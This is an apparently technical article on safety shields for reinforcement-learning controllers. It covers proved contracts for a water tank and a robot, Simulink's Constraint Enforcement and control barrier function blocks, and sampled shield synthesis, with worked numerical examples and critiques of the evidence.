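| | (b) A set time after a repair, at least degraded service is back | 169 |
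| | (c) A longer set time after a repair, full service is back | 259 |
| | (d) The level never falls below the minimum | 90 |
| Robot, late agent | (e) If no long delay has occurred, a moving robot keeps the evasion distance | 86 |
| | (f) After a long delay, a moving robot keeps at least the stopping distance | 46 |
| | (g) If delays become short again while the robot is beyond the evasion distance, it keeps that distance again | 77 |
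| Robot, sensor noise | (h) If no large error has occurred, a moving robot keeps the evasion distance | 70 |
| | (i) After a large error, a moving robot keeps at least the stopping distance | 62 |
| Robot, drift | (j) After severe drift, a moving robot keeps at least the stopping distance | 90 |

The set times in the first three properties depend on the tank and are easy to get wrong. Suppose the pumps in the example fail right after a decision, when the level is just over 2.2 m and demand is at the limit. An hour later the level is just over 1.9 m and degraded service begins. After two hours it is just over 1.8 m and the supply ends. Two hours therefore looks safe for property (a).

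But if the pumps fail 18 minutes after the decision, when the level is still just over 2.2 m, the level falls to 1.99 m by the next decision, which is enough for degraded service. An hour later it is at 1.89 m, so the supply ends 1 hour and 42 minutes after the failure. An attempt to prove property (a) with two hours would fail and expose the mistake.

Properties (b) and (c) are a little narrower than they sound. The formulas represent working pumps as an inflow equal to the maximum, so strictly the two properties don't apply when the agent runs working pumps below full speed.

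The robot's guarantees also differ between stressors. Property (g) restores the evasion distance after a period of long delays, but noise and drift have no equivalent property because their observers record only when high stress begins. After one large sensor error, the robot's verified guarantee stays at the shorter distance, however well the sensor works afterwards.

### How much work the proofs take

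The proofs of (b) and (c) took roughly two and three person-days, and each of the other eight took less than one, so all ten took roughly five to thirteen person-days. Proofs (b) and (c) also account for 428 of the 1,044 steps, although Adelt, Mensing and Herber caution that step counts are only a rough measure of effort, since a clever invariant can shorten a proof. The proofs differ in length because some need more complex invariants. The invariant for the minimum level needs only one condition on the water level, while the one for a return to full service also has to connect the level with the time since the repair, through several decisions and two changes of service level.

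Thirteen days is a short time for a water system that will run for decades, but the two models were small and the people who did the proofs had designed the method. An engineer new to dL would need longer. The figures also leave out the work of choosing service levels, thresholds and bounds for each stressor. When the paper was written, Simulink2dL could not add the stressors automatically, and Adelt, Mensing and Herber list this as future work.

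Adelt, Mensing and Herber rely mainly on the patterns to reduce the effort required. An engineer who wants to add a leak or a late agent can copy a few lines instead of inventing them, and derive the contract from the worst-case formula. This plausibly saves effort, but the researchers don't compare the effort with and without the patterns, and they demonstrate them on two systems they already knew well.

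Automation may reduce the proof work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) pursues this with large language models. A theorem prover checks each step regardless of its source, so it would reject a faulty proof. It would still accept a correct proof of the wrong contract, which makes writing contracts harder to automate than proving them.

### What the caution costs in service

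Allowing for pump failures requires a permanent reserve of water, even if the pumps never fail. With reliable pumps at full speed, the example tank could supply 0.3 m/h at its minimum level of 1.8 m. With the failure clause, it may supply that much only at 2.2 m or above, so the reserve is 0.4 m. The evaluation consists of proofs, so it doesn't measure how much such reserves reduce a trained agent's performance.

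Adelt, Mensing and Herber suggest that designers can tune the number of service levels. More levels make the decline gentler but can require more water. Suppose a designer adds a level with a supply of 0.2 m/h and keeps the rule that a failure lowers service by at most one level per hour. The new level needs 2.1 m of water in the tank, so that a failure still leaves 1.9 m for the next level down. Full service must now leave 2.1 m after a failure, so it needs 2.4 m instead of 2.2 m. Consumers get more water than before when the tank is between 2.1 and 2.2 m, and less when it is between 2.2 and 2.4 m.

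Another remedy is to replace fixed bounds with measured ones. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that update their safety model from what the agent has observed, using rules that keep the inferences statistically sound. Such a shield could start by assuming a leak of up to 0.1 m/h and lower that bound as measurements come in. The safety guarantee then becomes probabilistic, because measurements can be misleading. This seems a good trade for leaks, since a tank produces data on them every hour. Measured bounds would help much less with pump failures, because years without a failure don't rule one out in the next hour.

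### Deriving contracts from structured English

The templates by Adelt, Farrell and colleagues for writing contracts in everyday language extend NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which accepts requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) explains that a FRETISH sentence can name an operating mode, a condition, a component, a timing and a response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are mandatory. One of the paper's requirements for an inspection rover is "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0".

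FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic, which describes how conditions hold over time. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a newer version in which a requirement can include a probability. FRET can also produce input for a model checker and for runtime monitors, but in early 2025 Farrell and colleagues noted that it had no automatic translation for theorem-proving methods such as Event-B. They did this translation by hand in their case studies.

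The templates provide such a route for dL. After an engineer fills one in, FRET helps to derive both the property for the system proof and the contract for the agent. Adelt, Farrell and colleagues report deriving the properties and contracts they needed in several case studies.

For the tank, the safety property might be stated as "Reservoir shall always satisfy h >= 1.8". The contract also depends on the worst-case reaction, so someone who knows the plant has to specify whether the pumps can fail and how late the agent can be, neither of which is in the requirement.

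Writing requirements in FRETISH can help reveal such facts. For an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner gave Farrell and colleagues 14 requirements in ordinary language. After discussions with the partner's experts and a study of 20 test cases, they had 42 requirements. Several concern flight under disturbances, such as faulty sensors.

Engineers can still make mistakes in restricted English. If the engineer forgets the word "always" in the reservoir's requirement, FRET uses its default timing, "eventually". A tank that reaches 1.8 m once and then runs dry would satisfy the resulting temporal formula. FRET draws a diagram of each requirement's meaning next to the text, which may help the engineer notice the mistake.

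## Simulink's Constraint Enforcement block

Researchers wrote and proved the contracts for the robot and the tank outside Simulink. Since 2021, Simulink has also had the Constraint Enforcement block, which engineers can use to correct unsafe actions without a theorem prover. The block sits between a controller and the machine. At each sample, it outputs the action that satisfies a set of limits and is closest to the one the controller proposed. This method, called projection, works with any controller, learned or not, but whether the machine is safe depends on where the limits come from.

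### The calculation at each step

MathWorks' *Constraint Enforcement* gives the problem that the block solves:

```
minimise     |u − u0|²
subject to   f(x) + g(x)·u ≤ c
             u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max
```

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under linear inequalities. The symbols mean the following:

- `u0` is the action that the agent proposes, and `u` is the action that the block outputs.
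- `x` is the current state of the machine.
- `f(x)` is, in the MathWorks examples, the value that the limited quantity would have at the next sample if the action were zero.
- `g(x)` is how much each unit of action adds to that value.
- `c` is the limit.
- `u_min` and `u_max` are the smallest and largest permitted actions. The block applies them only if the engineer connects them.

If there are several limits, f(x) and c have one entry per limit, and g(x) has one row per limit and one column per action.

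MathWorks' *Train Reinforcement Learning Agent with Constraint Enforcement* uses a ball on a line. The agent sets the ball's speed, between −1 and 1, every 0.1 s. The ball must stay between 0 and 1, and the block aims for 0.1 to 0.9 to leave some slack. Suppose that a speed of u moves the ball by 0.1u in one sample, the ball is at 0.85, and the agent proposes full speed to the right:

1. Without a correction, the ball would reach 0.85 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.95.
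2. The upper limit requires 0.85 + 0.1u ≤ 0.9, so u ≤ 0.5.
3. The lower limit requires −0.85 − 0.1u ≤ −0.1, so u ≥ −7.5.
4. The speed limits require −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.
5. All speeds from −1 to 0.5 pass, and the closest to the proposal is 0.5.

The block clips a single proposed action to a range, but when there are several actions, it may change all of them. For the water tank at 2.0 m, an engineer could enter f = −2.0, g = (−1, 1) and c = −1.8, with the inflow and the supply limit as the two actions. The block would then change the rejected pair of 0.1 and 0.5 m/h to the nearest safe pair, 0.2 and 0.4 m/h.

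By default, the solver runs every 0.1 s, allows constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ and stops after 200 iterations. If it reaches that limit, the block outputs the action the solver has reached. MathWorks calls this action suboptimal and doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the constraints.

### When no action satisfies the constraints

The limits can also contradict one another. Each training episode starts the ball at a random position between 0 and 1, so about a fifth of them begin outside the range of 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the ball starts at 1.00 and a speed of u moves it by only 0.09u. It would need a speed of −1.11 to get back to 0.9 in one sample, but the limit is −1. Two settings, both off by default, determine what the block does next. If the agent proposes 0.3, the outcomes are:

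| Setting | Output | Ball at the next sample |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (default) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ignore the constraints | 0.3 | 1.03 |
| Ignore the action bounds | −1.11 | 0.91, if the ball moves at its top speed of −1 |
| Ignore both | 0.3 | 1.03 |

In the default case, the ball is in the same position one sample later, so the problem still has no solution and the ball could stay there harmlessly for the whole episode. For a car whose action is an acceleration, however, an output of zero means the car continues at the same speed.

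The block has an optional output that reports whether the solver found a solution. An engineer can use this signal to switch to a fallback action, such as full braking, but has to build the switching logic.

### The ball

The ball example comes from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, who wanted an agent to break no limits even during training. They fit a model to recorded data that predicts the limited quantity one step ahead:

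```
next value  ≈  current value + g(x)·u
```

A small neural network computes g(x) from the state. The model is linear in the action, and if at most one limit matters at a time, the closest permitted action has a formula:

```
λ = max( 0, (current value + g·u0 − c) / (g·g) )
u = u0 − λ·g
```

For the ball at 0.85, λ is (0.85 + 0.1 − 0.9)/0.01 = 5, and u is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, as before. The Simulink block uses a general solver instead, so it can handle several active limits.

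Dalal and colleagues tested the method on a ball in one and three dimensions, and on a thruster-driven spaceship in a corridor and in a diamond-shaped arena. They trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Over ten training runs per task, the corrected agent never broke a limit. They also tried replacing the corrections with penalties near the walls. They tested six widths for the penalty zone, and every width led to a significant number of violations.

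MathWorks repeated only the one-dimensional task, with a network trained on about 1,000 random samples. It trained one agent with the block and one without, for 120 episodes of up to 300 steps. The agent with the block completed every episode and performed well within 40 episodes. The agent without it needed about 90 episodes to perform well and followed its target less closely, and some of its episodes ended early because the ball left the permitted range.

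Comparing the agents by number of episodes somewhat exaggerates the block's advantage, because an agent whose episodes end early gets less practice in each. MathWorks concludes from the full-length episodes that the block ensures the ball never leaves its range. But even if the 120 episodes had been independent tests, they would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a violation rate of one episode in 40.

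The network's accuracy is also a concern. MathWorks reports a root-mean-square error of 0.091 and calls it small, but the error is nearly as large as the quantity the network estimates, which is how far the ball moves per unit of speed and should be about 0.1. At full speed, an error of this size would use up almost all of the slack. The network may be more accurate than this figure suggests. In a related MathWorks example, *Learn and Apply Constraints for PID Controllers*, the training targets are changes in state divided by the action. If the ball's targets are similar, samples with a speed near zero could inflate the average.

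Even a low prediction error wouldn't show that the network prevents violations well. Dalal and colleagues found that with data collected by holding one random action for a whole episode, the network had a lower average error but prevented violations less well than with more varied data.

### Cruise control and lane keeping

In MathWorks' *Train RL Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control with Constraint Enforcement*, a car follows another at up to 30 m/s. MathWorks' *Train RL Agent for Lane Keeping Assist with Constraint Enforcement* uses a car that travels at 15 m/s while the agent picks one of 31 steering angles. Both cars follow linear equations, so a least-squares fit to 1,000 random samples is enough to find f and g:

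| | Ball | Cruise control | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the block | Position from 0.1 to 0.9 | Speed from 10 to 30.5 m/s, distance at least 5 m | At most 0.9 m from the centreline |
| Source of the functions | Neural network | Least squares | Least squares |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.091 | 0.0008 m for distance, about 10⁻¹⁴ m/s for speed | 0.0009 m |
| Training with the block | No early endings, good within 40 episodes | No early endings | No early endings |
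| Training without the block | Some early endings, good after about 90 episodes | Some early endings | No comparison |

MathWorks does not report how many episodes it took to train a good cruise-control agent. A cruise-control episode ends early only if the cars collide or the following car rolls backwards. A full-length episode therefore had no collisions, but the distance may still have fallen to 5 m or less.

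The fits are excellent, but the cruise-control constraint has a more basic weakness. It covers only the distance 0.1 s ahead, and acceleration hardly changes a car's position in that time. If the car is driving at 25 m/s, 5.9 m behind a car moving at a steady 15 m/s, the distance at the next sample will be 4.9 m without braking. Braking at 10 m/s², the most this car can do, would add only 5 cm. Keeping the required 5 m would take 20 m/s², even if the brakes responded at once.

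If the block has the car's braking limit as a bound, no action satisfies the constraints, and the block outputs zero by default. This repeats at every later sample, and the car hits the one in front at a relative speed of 10 m/s. Full braking would have avoided the collision, because it removes this speed difference within 5 m. Without the bound, the block would output a braking command of 20 m/s², which the car cannot achieve, and the car would brake as hard as it could.

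The training runs were unlikely to reach such a situation because the cars started at least 31 m apart, with the lead car 5 m/s faster.

Lane keeping has the same weakness. A car 0.85 m off centre and pointing 0.1 radians outwards drifts another 15 cm in one sample, and the sharpest permitted steering reduces that drift by only a few centimetres.

In the MathWorks video *Constraint Enforcement for Improved Safety*, Douglas (2021) describes a trade-off in choosing the sample time. A long step makes the prediction unreliable, while a short one may require a larger correction than the machine can deliver. In the demonstration, the block holds a signal at a limit of 1.1, but only with a large, sudden change in the control action.

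A margin at the limits can make up for some inertia. The spaceship that Dalal and colleagues tested also had inertia, and a margin of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1 was enough in their runs. But a faster vehicle takes longer to stop, so it needs a larger margin. Unlike a fixed margin, the proved stopping-distance condition takes this into account.

### What a proved contract would add

The block enforces an inequality on the predicted next state. If the functions are fitted to data, the true next state differs from the prediction by an unknown amount, and the average error over a set of data points doesn't bound the error in situations outside that set. The prediction also doesn't cover what happens between time steps or whether a safe action will exist at the next step.

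These gaps remain even when the equations are known. MathWorks' *Enforce Constraints for PID Controllers* derives the functions from the equation x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u, with a limit of 1 on x. It predicts the next state by assuming that the rate of change stays constant over each 0.1 s sample. At x = 0.5, this allows an action of 4.4, which gives a predicted state of exactly 1. But the rate rises as x grows, so the true state reaches 1.15. In the MathWorks simulation, x stayed below 1, as it did in the version with learned functions, so the problem didn't appear in either run.

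A proof has to cover all of these cases. For the ball it is short, because the example gives the equations. The ball's actual speed w approaches the commanded speed u with a time constant τ of 0.01 s. If the agent commanded a stop, the ball would come to rest at x + τw. This resting point moves at exactly the commanded speed, which gives the contract

```
0  ≤  x + τ·w + u·T_S  ≤  1
```

If the resting point is in the range at both ends of a sample, it is in the range throughout, because it moves at a constant speed. The ball always moves towards its resting point, so a ball that starts inside the range can't leave it. A command of zero always satisfies the contract, so there is always a safe action.

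This contract is linear in u, so an engineer could prove it in KeYmaera X and then enter it in the Constraint Enforcement block. It needs no slack beyond the solver's tiny tolerance, so the agent could use the whole range. This would help in the MathWorks example, where a fifth of the targets lie in the outer tenth at each end of the range, which the slack excludes.

The stopping-distance condition for the car isn't linear in the acceleration, but an engineer can solve it for the highest safe acceleration and pass that value to the block as u_max. This limit is −2.2 m/s² when the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m from an obstacle, with a sample time of 1 s. The block then clips any acceleration above the limit, but the safety argument depends on the proof.

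MathWorks' *Constraint Enforcement for Control Design* warns that the block changes the behaviour of the control loop, for example its stability margins, and that users must verify the controller and the block together.

### Control barrier functions and other newer blocks

MathWorks' *Assurance Mechanisms* lists four newer blocks that correct actions in a similar way. The Passivity Enforcement block (2023) makes a system lose energy over time, and the Control Lyapunov Function block (2026) makes it settle. The Control Barrier Function (2022) and High-Order Control Barrier Function (2026) blocks keep the system inside a safe region.

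A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive when the state is safe. MathWorks' *Control Barrier Function* gives the constraint, which with the default settings amounts to

```
h′ + 10·h  ≥  0
```

The state may approach the boundary of the safe region, but it must approach more slowly as it gets closer. In a comparison of methods, MathWorks' *Improve PID Design to Handle Plant Constraints* lists formal safety guarantees as an advantage of the barrier function blocks but not of the Constraint Enforcement block.

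The guarantee depends on the engineer supplying h and a correct model of the machine, and the constraint applies only to the rate of change at the moment of the calculation. Suppose a ball moves at exactly the commanded speed, with h = 1 − x. At x = 0.95, the constraint allows a speed of up to 0.5. At that speed, if the block runs every 0.1 s (the default), the ball reaches exactly 1.00 before the next correction. If the block runs every 0.2 s, the ball reaches 1.05, which is past the limit.

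For a car, the acceleration affects the distance only through the speed, so the engineer needs the high-order block. With its default settings and h = d − 5, the constraint is

```
h″ + 2·h′ + h  ≥  0
```

When a car is closing at 10 m/s on another car moving at constant speed, it is no longer allowed to accelerate at a distance of 25 m, and at 20 m it must brake at 5 m/s² or more. The constraint in the cruise-control example wouldn't intervene until the distance was about 6 m.

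According to MathWorks' *High-Order Control Barrier Function*, the system must start inside the safe region. A moving car can be more than 5 m away and still be outside that region. At 10 m and the same closing speed, the constraint requires 15 m/s² of braking, and a car that only just satisfied it would still come closer than 5 m after one second. Brake limits can also leave the block without a solution, and then too it outputs zero.

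MathWorks' *Add Safety Constraint to Simulate Two-Link Robot with SAC Agent* adds the high-order block to an agent already trained to move a robot arm. MathWorks placed an obstacle in the way and ran one simulation with the block and one without. The arm's tip avoided the obstacle only when the block was present. This shows a practical advantage over retraining, since the agent didn't change. MathWorks notes that the method needs information about the machine and often gives suboptimal movements.

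MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* again tells engineers to verify the combined system. A dL proof could cover the choice of h, the sample time and the action limits together.

### Returning the corrected action to the agent

As with any shield, an agent that trains with the block learns incorrectly if it attributes the result of a corrected action to the action it proposed. The RL Agent block has an optional last-action port to prevent this. The engineer connects the action that the machine received, delayed by one sample, to this port, and the agent stores that action instead of the one it proposed. MathWorks warns that only off-policy agents, which can learn from actions they did not choose, should use the port. MathWorks' *Custom Training Loop with Simulink Action Noise* uses it to give an agent controlling a convoy of trucks its actions as randomly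 changed by the model.

In the forum thread *Modifying the control actions to safe ones*, Sayed (2022) describes the same problem with a safety correction. The agent kept storing its unsafe proposals and couldn't learn from the corrected actions. Sayed solved this with the last-action port. The lane-keeping agent would need an extra step, because the block can output an angle that isn't among the agent's 31 actions, such as 3.4 degrees.

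The RL Agent block's external-action port receives an action that can replace the agent's own. When the signal at a second port is 1 rather than 0, the block outputs the external action and uses it for learning. A human expert can use this to take over temporarily, and MathWorks also uses the port to send random actions to the machine when collecting data for the constraint functions.

The port doesn't suit a monitor that evaluates the agent's proposed action. Such a monitor has to read the RL Agent block's output, but that output would depend on the monitor's result in the same instant. A one-sample delay would break this loop, but the monitor would then evaluate an old proposal. The port can still implement a simpler rule that depends only on the state, such as "brake whenever the distance is below 15 m", although this rule also overrides safe proposals.

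A contract monitor is better placed after the RL Agent block, with its output sent both to the machine and back through the last-action port. In either case, engineers should check what their agent stores. In a 2024 forum thread, *RL Agent External action not properly used in SAC*, a user reports that an off-policy agent learned from external actions only after they had also connected the last-action port.

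On-policy agents learn only from their own choices, so they can't use the last-action port. An engineer can instead treat the monitor as part of the environment and let the agent store the actions it proposes. The agent then learns what happens when it proposes a speed of 1 for a monitored ball, and what it learns is accurate as long as the monitor stays in place after training.

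## Safe actions computed by sampling a simulation

Working out the worst case to write a contract by hand can be hard when a system's dynamics are complicated. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) computes the safe actions by simulation instead. The engineer supplies a model that runs in a simulator, a list of actions and a definition of the unsafe states. The computer produces a table listing the safe actions for each small region of the state space, and the shield looks up the current state in that table.

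### Cells, samples and a game

The main example is a ball that an agent has to keep bouncing. Every 0.1 s, the agent decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only at a height of 4 m or more. If the ball is rising at speed v, a hit sends it down at between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4 m/s. If it is falling at less than 4 m/s, a hit speeds it up to 4 m/s. At each bounce, the ball keeps a random 85 to 97 per cent of its speed. The unsafe state is a dead ball, meaning one that is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less. Each hit is penalised, so the agent should hit as rarely as possible.

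The algorithm has six steps:

1. Divide the heights and velocities into rectangular cells.
2. Spread n sample points evenly along each dimension of every cell, which makes n² points per cell for the ball.
3. Simulate each action from each point for 0.1 s, and record the cell where the ball ends up.
4. Remove every cell that contains an unsafe state.
5. Remove every cell in which each action can lead to a removed cell, and repeat this until nothing changes.
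6. In the cells that remain, allow the actions whose recorded cells all remain too.

Step 5 amounts to solving a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks the worst of the recorded cells.

As an illustration, take a cell far larger than any that Brorholt and colleagues used, with the ball 0 to 1 m above the ground and rising at 10 to 11 m/s. It is too low to hit, so both actions have the same result. With two points per dimension, the samples are the corners (strictly, points just inside the upper edges):

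| Start | After 0.1 s | Recorded cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m, 10 m/s | 0.95 m, 9.02 m/s | 0–1 m, 9–10 m/s |
| 1 m, 10 m/s | 1.95 m, 9.02 m/s | 1–2 m, 9–10 m/s |
| 0 m, 11 m/s | 1.05 m, 10.02 m/s | 1–2 m, 10–11 m/s |
| 1 m, 11 m/s | 2.05 m, 10.02 m/s | 2–3 m, 10–11 m/s |

A ball that starts at 0.99 m and 10.9 m/s ends up at 2.03 m and 9.92 m/s, in a fifth cell that none of the corners reaches. If this cell were unsafe, the table could still allow an action that leads there. Sampling four points per dimension would have found this cell.

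Too few samples can make the shield allow unsafe actions, but large cells cause the opposite error and make it forbid safe ones. Every ball in the original cell has enough energy to rise to at least 5.1 m. But the first recorded cell also contains a ball at ground level moving at 9 m/s, which can rise to only 4.1 m, and the opponent may continue from there. In the game, the ball can therefore lose a metre of its peak height in a tenth of a second of free flight, when a real ball would lose none.

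### Grid sizes, computing times and observed safety

Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield for the ball in a million runs, with the shield correcting an agent that chose actions at random. They also computed one shield without sampling, using JuliaReach, a program that calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the ball can reach from a cell.

| Cells | Method | Computing time | Outcome |
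|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 900,000 | 4 points | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 900,000 | 16 points | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | 4 points | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | 16 points | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

JuliaReach failed to find a shield with the larger cells. Even with the smaller cells, it ran for more than 24 hours at a coarser time step without showing that the starting state was safe.

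Sampling also produced shields for three other systems, with two to four sample points per dimension. Computing the shields took 13 to 36 minutes for a cruise control with 1.5 million cells, 16 to 79 minutes for a voltage converter with 7 million, and half an hour to five and a half hours for an oil pump with 1.1 million. No test run with these shields was unsafe.

On a coarser grid for the converter, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed its tests, but with three or four points the algorithm found no safe strategy from the starting state. With more samples, it had found more cells that the opponent could choose. The two-point shield probably existed only because its missing transitions offset the overly conservative analysis caused by the large cells.

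### Why the evidence is statistical

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way is safe if the record of reachable cells is complete, but sampling can't establish that it is. In a test with 100 million random states of the ball, sampling three points per dimension captured more than 99 per cent of the transitions. But the agent makes 1,200 decisions in a two-minute run, so a 1 per cent gap would mean about a dozen unrecorded transitions per run. Most would be harmless because neighbouring cells usually have the same safe actions, but the algorithm doesn't check this.

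If a million runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 200,000, at 99 per cent confidence. This matches the 99.9995 per cent safety that Brorholt and colleagues report for the other three systems. They report 99.9999 per cent for the ball, which would require about five million runs without a failure. If each run lasts two minutes, one failure in 200,000 runs is about one every nine months of continuous play.

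The tests used a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and so would seldom challenge the shield. In the ball example, however, a random agent may be an easy test because it hits the ball more often than necessary, which keeps the ball high. An agent that tries to hit the ball as little as possible has a reason to stay near the edge of the safe region.

The definition of safety also covers only the states at decision times. A modeller can catch violations between those times by adding a variable that permanently records any violation, so that it is still visible at the next sample.

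### Fewer cells and smaller tables

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity. Energy stays constant in free flight, so cells based on energy avoid most of the false loss of height. This method needed 650 cells and 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.6 million cells and 19 minutes for the earlier grid. Polar coordinates cut the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300 for a satellite that has to avoid obstacles.

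An engineer has to find suitable coordinates first. Energy and height, for example, don't work for the ball because they don't determine whether it is rising or falling. With those coordinates, the algorithm marks every cell unsafe. For a pole balanced on a cart, the researchers knew of no useful conserved quantity, so they fitted a curve to a rough shield instead. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

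The satellite example also shows that an imprecise shield can make agents perform worse than they would with no shield. Agents trained without a shield scored 1.12 on average, where a higher score means more destinations reached. They scored 0.79 with the shield computed in the original coordinates and 1.50 with the more precise shield computed in polar coordinates.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automated the method for models written in Uppaal, a modelling and verification program. The tool computed a ball shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds, then merged neighbouring cells with the same safe actions into 2,972 regions, which makes the shield easier to store on a small controller. An agent trained under a shield used hits sparingly, about 35 per two-minute run, and none of 10,000 test runs failed. The true failure rate could still be as high as one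 in 1,900 runs.

The automation also weakens the sampling. In 2023 the researchers covered random effects systematically or used the worst value, such as a bounce that keeps only 85 per cent of the speed. The 2025 tool draws these effects at random, so it may miss rare cases. Users can reduce this risk by repeating the draws.

### Enforcement during training or only afterwards

An engineer can switch on the finished shield before training or add it to an agent that has already learned without one. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* compares the two. In the cruise control, where the agent should follow another car closely without hitting it, the researchers also varied how a shield added after training chooses among several safe actions:

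| Use of the shield | Cost (lower is better) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| After training, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training as well | 6,912 | not applicable |

Using the shield during training reduced the cost by 39 per cent. Adding it only after training achieved about a seventh of that reduction, even with the best choice of substitute actions. An agent trained without the shield can learn a strategy that relies on unsafe actions, and when the shield later replaces those actions, the agent ends up in situations for which it has no good plan.

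The timing of the shield seems to explain most of the difference in this system. The type of shield also varied, because Brorholt and colleagues used masking during training and replacement afterwards. But letting a trained agent take its preferred safe action is equivalent to masking, and this barely changed the cost.

Other agents trained without a shield and received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. Larger penalties made the agents safer but didn't guarantee safety. The agents with little or no penalty achieved the lowest costs of all by breaking the safety rule.

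### Comparing masking, replacement and projection

A table of safe actions makes masking easy because the whole list is available before the agent chooses. But replacement did best in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, which gave all three methods the same set of safe states and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. The main comparison used a version of replacement that picked a safe action at random.

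Part of the ranking may reflect how the other methods were implemented. The masking tested for continuous actions, which is limited to centred boxes, did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. Projection often left few safe actions for the next step, as in the car example, and small rounding errors sometimes left the optimizer without a solution.

Training the agent on the corrected action instead of the proposed one helped under projection but hurt under replacement, especially for an on-policy algorithm. With a penalty for each unsafe proposal, both methods earned more reward than the average unshielded agent.

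Krasowski and colleagues also review earlier comparisons, whose rankings differ. In one driving study, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another, the agent with masking reached its goal less often, perhaps because it had only three actions to choose from. In an energy-management study, a fixed fallback performed better than random safe actions. An engineer therefore has little reason to avoid masking when the table already exists.

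A more recent shield by Jin and colleagues checks whether the agent's policy remains safe for several steps. If it doesn't, the shield simulates those steps, including its own corrections, and uses the predicted rewards to choose which safe action to substitute. In grid-world experiments, even short simulations could be enough to find the best path.

### Do agents come to depend on the shield?

An agent that trains under a shield never tries the forbidden actions. Suppose a Q-learning table starts with a cost of zero for every action. The permitted actions acquire realistic costs during training, while the forbidden ones stay at zero. If someone then removes the shield, the agent will choose the actions that the shield blocked.

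*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports tests of a shield that blocks moves with a high risk of collision in a two-player version of the game Snake. One simple Q-learning agent trained with the shield and another without it, and each then played 100 games with the shield on. The agent trained with the shield won 96 games, and the other won 54. This again supports training agents under the conditions in which they will be used, but it doesn't show how either agent would play without the shield. In experiments with a neural-network agent, every version trained with a shield earned more reward during training than the unshielded version, but those rewards were also measured with the shield on.

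A shield can give the agent some of the missing information. In the same experiments, one version of the shield subtracted 100 points for every action it blocked, so the agent learned which moves were dangerous without making them.

Training with a shield can still help an agent after the shield is removed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), the researchers either switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes or phased it out gradually. The agents kept outperforming those trained without a shield, because the shield had helped them find a rare reward early. Gradual removal also led to considerably fewer safety violations than training without a shield, but it did not prevent them all, so an engineer who needs a guarantee has to leave the shield on.

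### Deriving the conditions symbolically

Control-envelope synthesis derives the safe actions as formulas. A control envelope is a hybrid program that leaves the controller a choice among safe actions, like the car's program with its test for accelerating. Synthesis starts with blank tests and calculates the conditions to fill them. One way to do this is to pick a fallback action, find the states from which that action keeps the system safe forever, and allow any other action that leads back to such a state. Using full braking as the fallback gives the stop-line inequality.

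For the ball, the fallback can be to hit at the first decision above 4 m on every way up. Suppose the ball passes 4 m at speed u. It loses at most 0.98 m/s before the next decision, so the hit adds at least this much energy per kilogram:

```
( (0.9·w + 4)² − w² ) / 2        with  w = u − 0.98
```

At the next bounce, the ball keeps at least 0.85², or 72 per cent, of its energy. The hit makes up for this loss if u is at least 4.1 m/s, the value at which the ball would peak at 4.86 m without the hit. So if the ball has enough energy to reach 4.86 m after one bounce, it will also have enough after every later bounce, as long as the agent uses the fallback.

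The agent may skip a hit if the ball will still have this much energy after the next bounce. Its current peak height H must then be at least 4.86/0.7225, or 6.73 m:

```
H ≥ 6.73   ∨   hit at the first decision above 4 m        with  H = p + v²/(2g)
```

This one line replaces a table with millions of cells, and the argument holds for any number of bounces. It is stricter than necessary, because below 6.73 m the agent may never wait under it for a later decision during the same ascent. Deriving it required knowing that energy matters, choosing a fallback and identifying the worst bounce.

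A computer can do some of this work, but Brorholt and colleagues note that deciding exactly which cells the ball can reach may take doubly exponential time. If the equations include trigonometric functions, as those of a swinging pole do, the problem is undecidable in general.

| | Sampled cells | Control envelope in dL |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the engineer | Build a simulation, choose variables, bounds, cell size and samples | Write the equations, find a fallback or invariant, guide the proof |
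| Main limit on size | Number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables | Arithmetic gets harder with each variable and with complicated equations |
| Guarantee | Statistical, for the simulated model | Proof for every run of the model |

The sampled method saves the most work when a simulation already exists for training, because building a model can otherwise be the main task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a Python tool that computes shields for finite models and connects them to standard learning software, but they say that modelling can take considerable effort and expertise.

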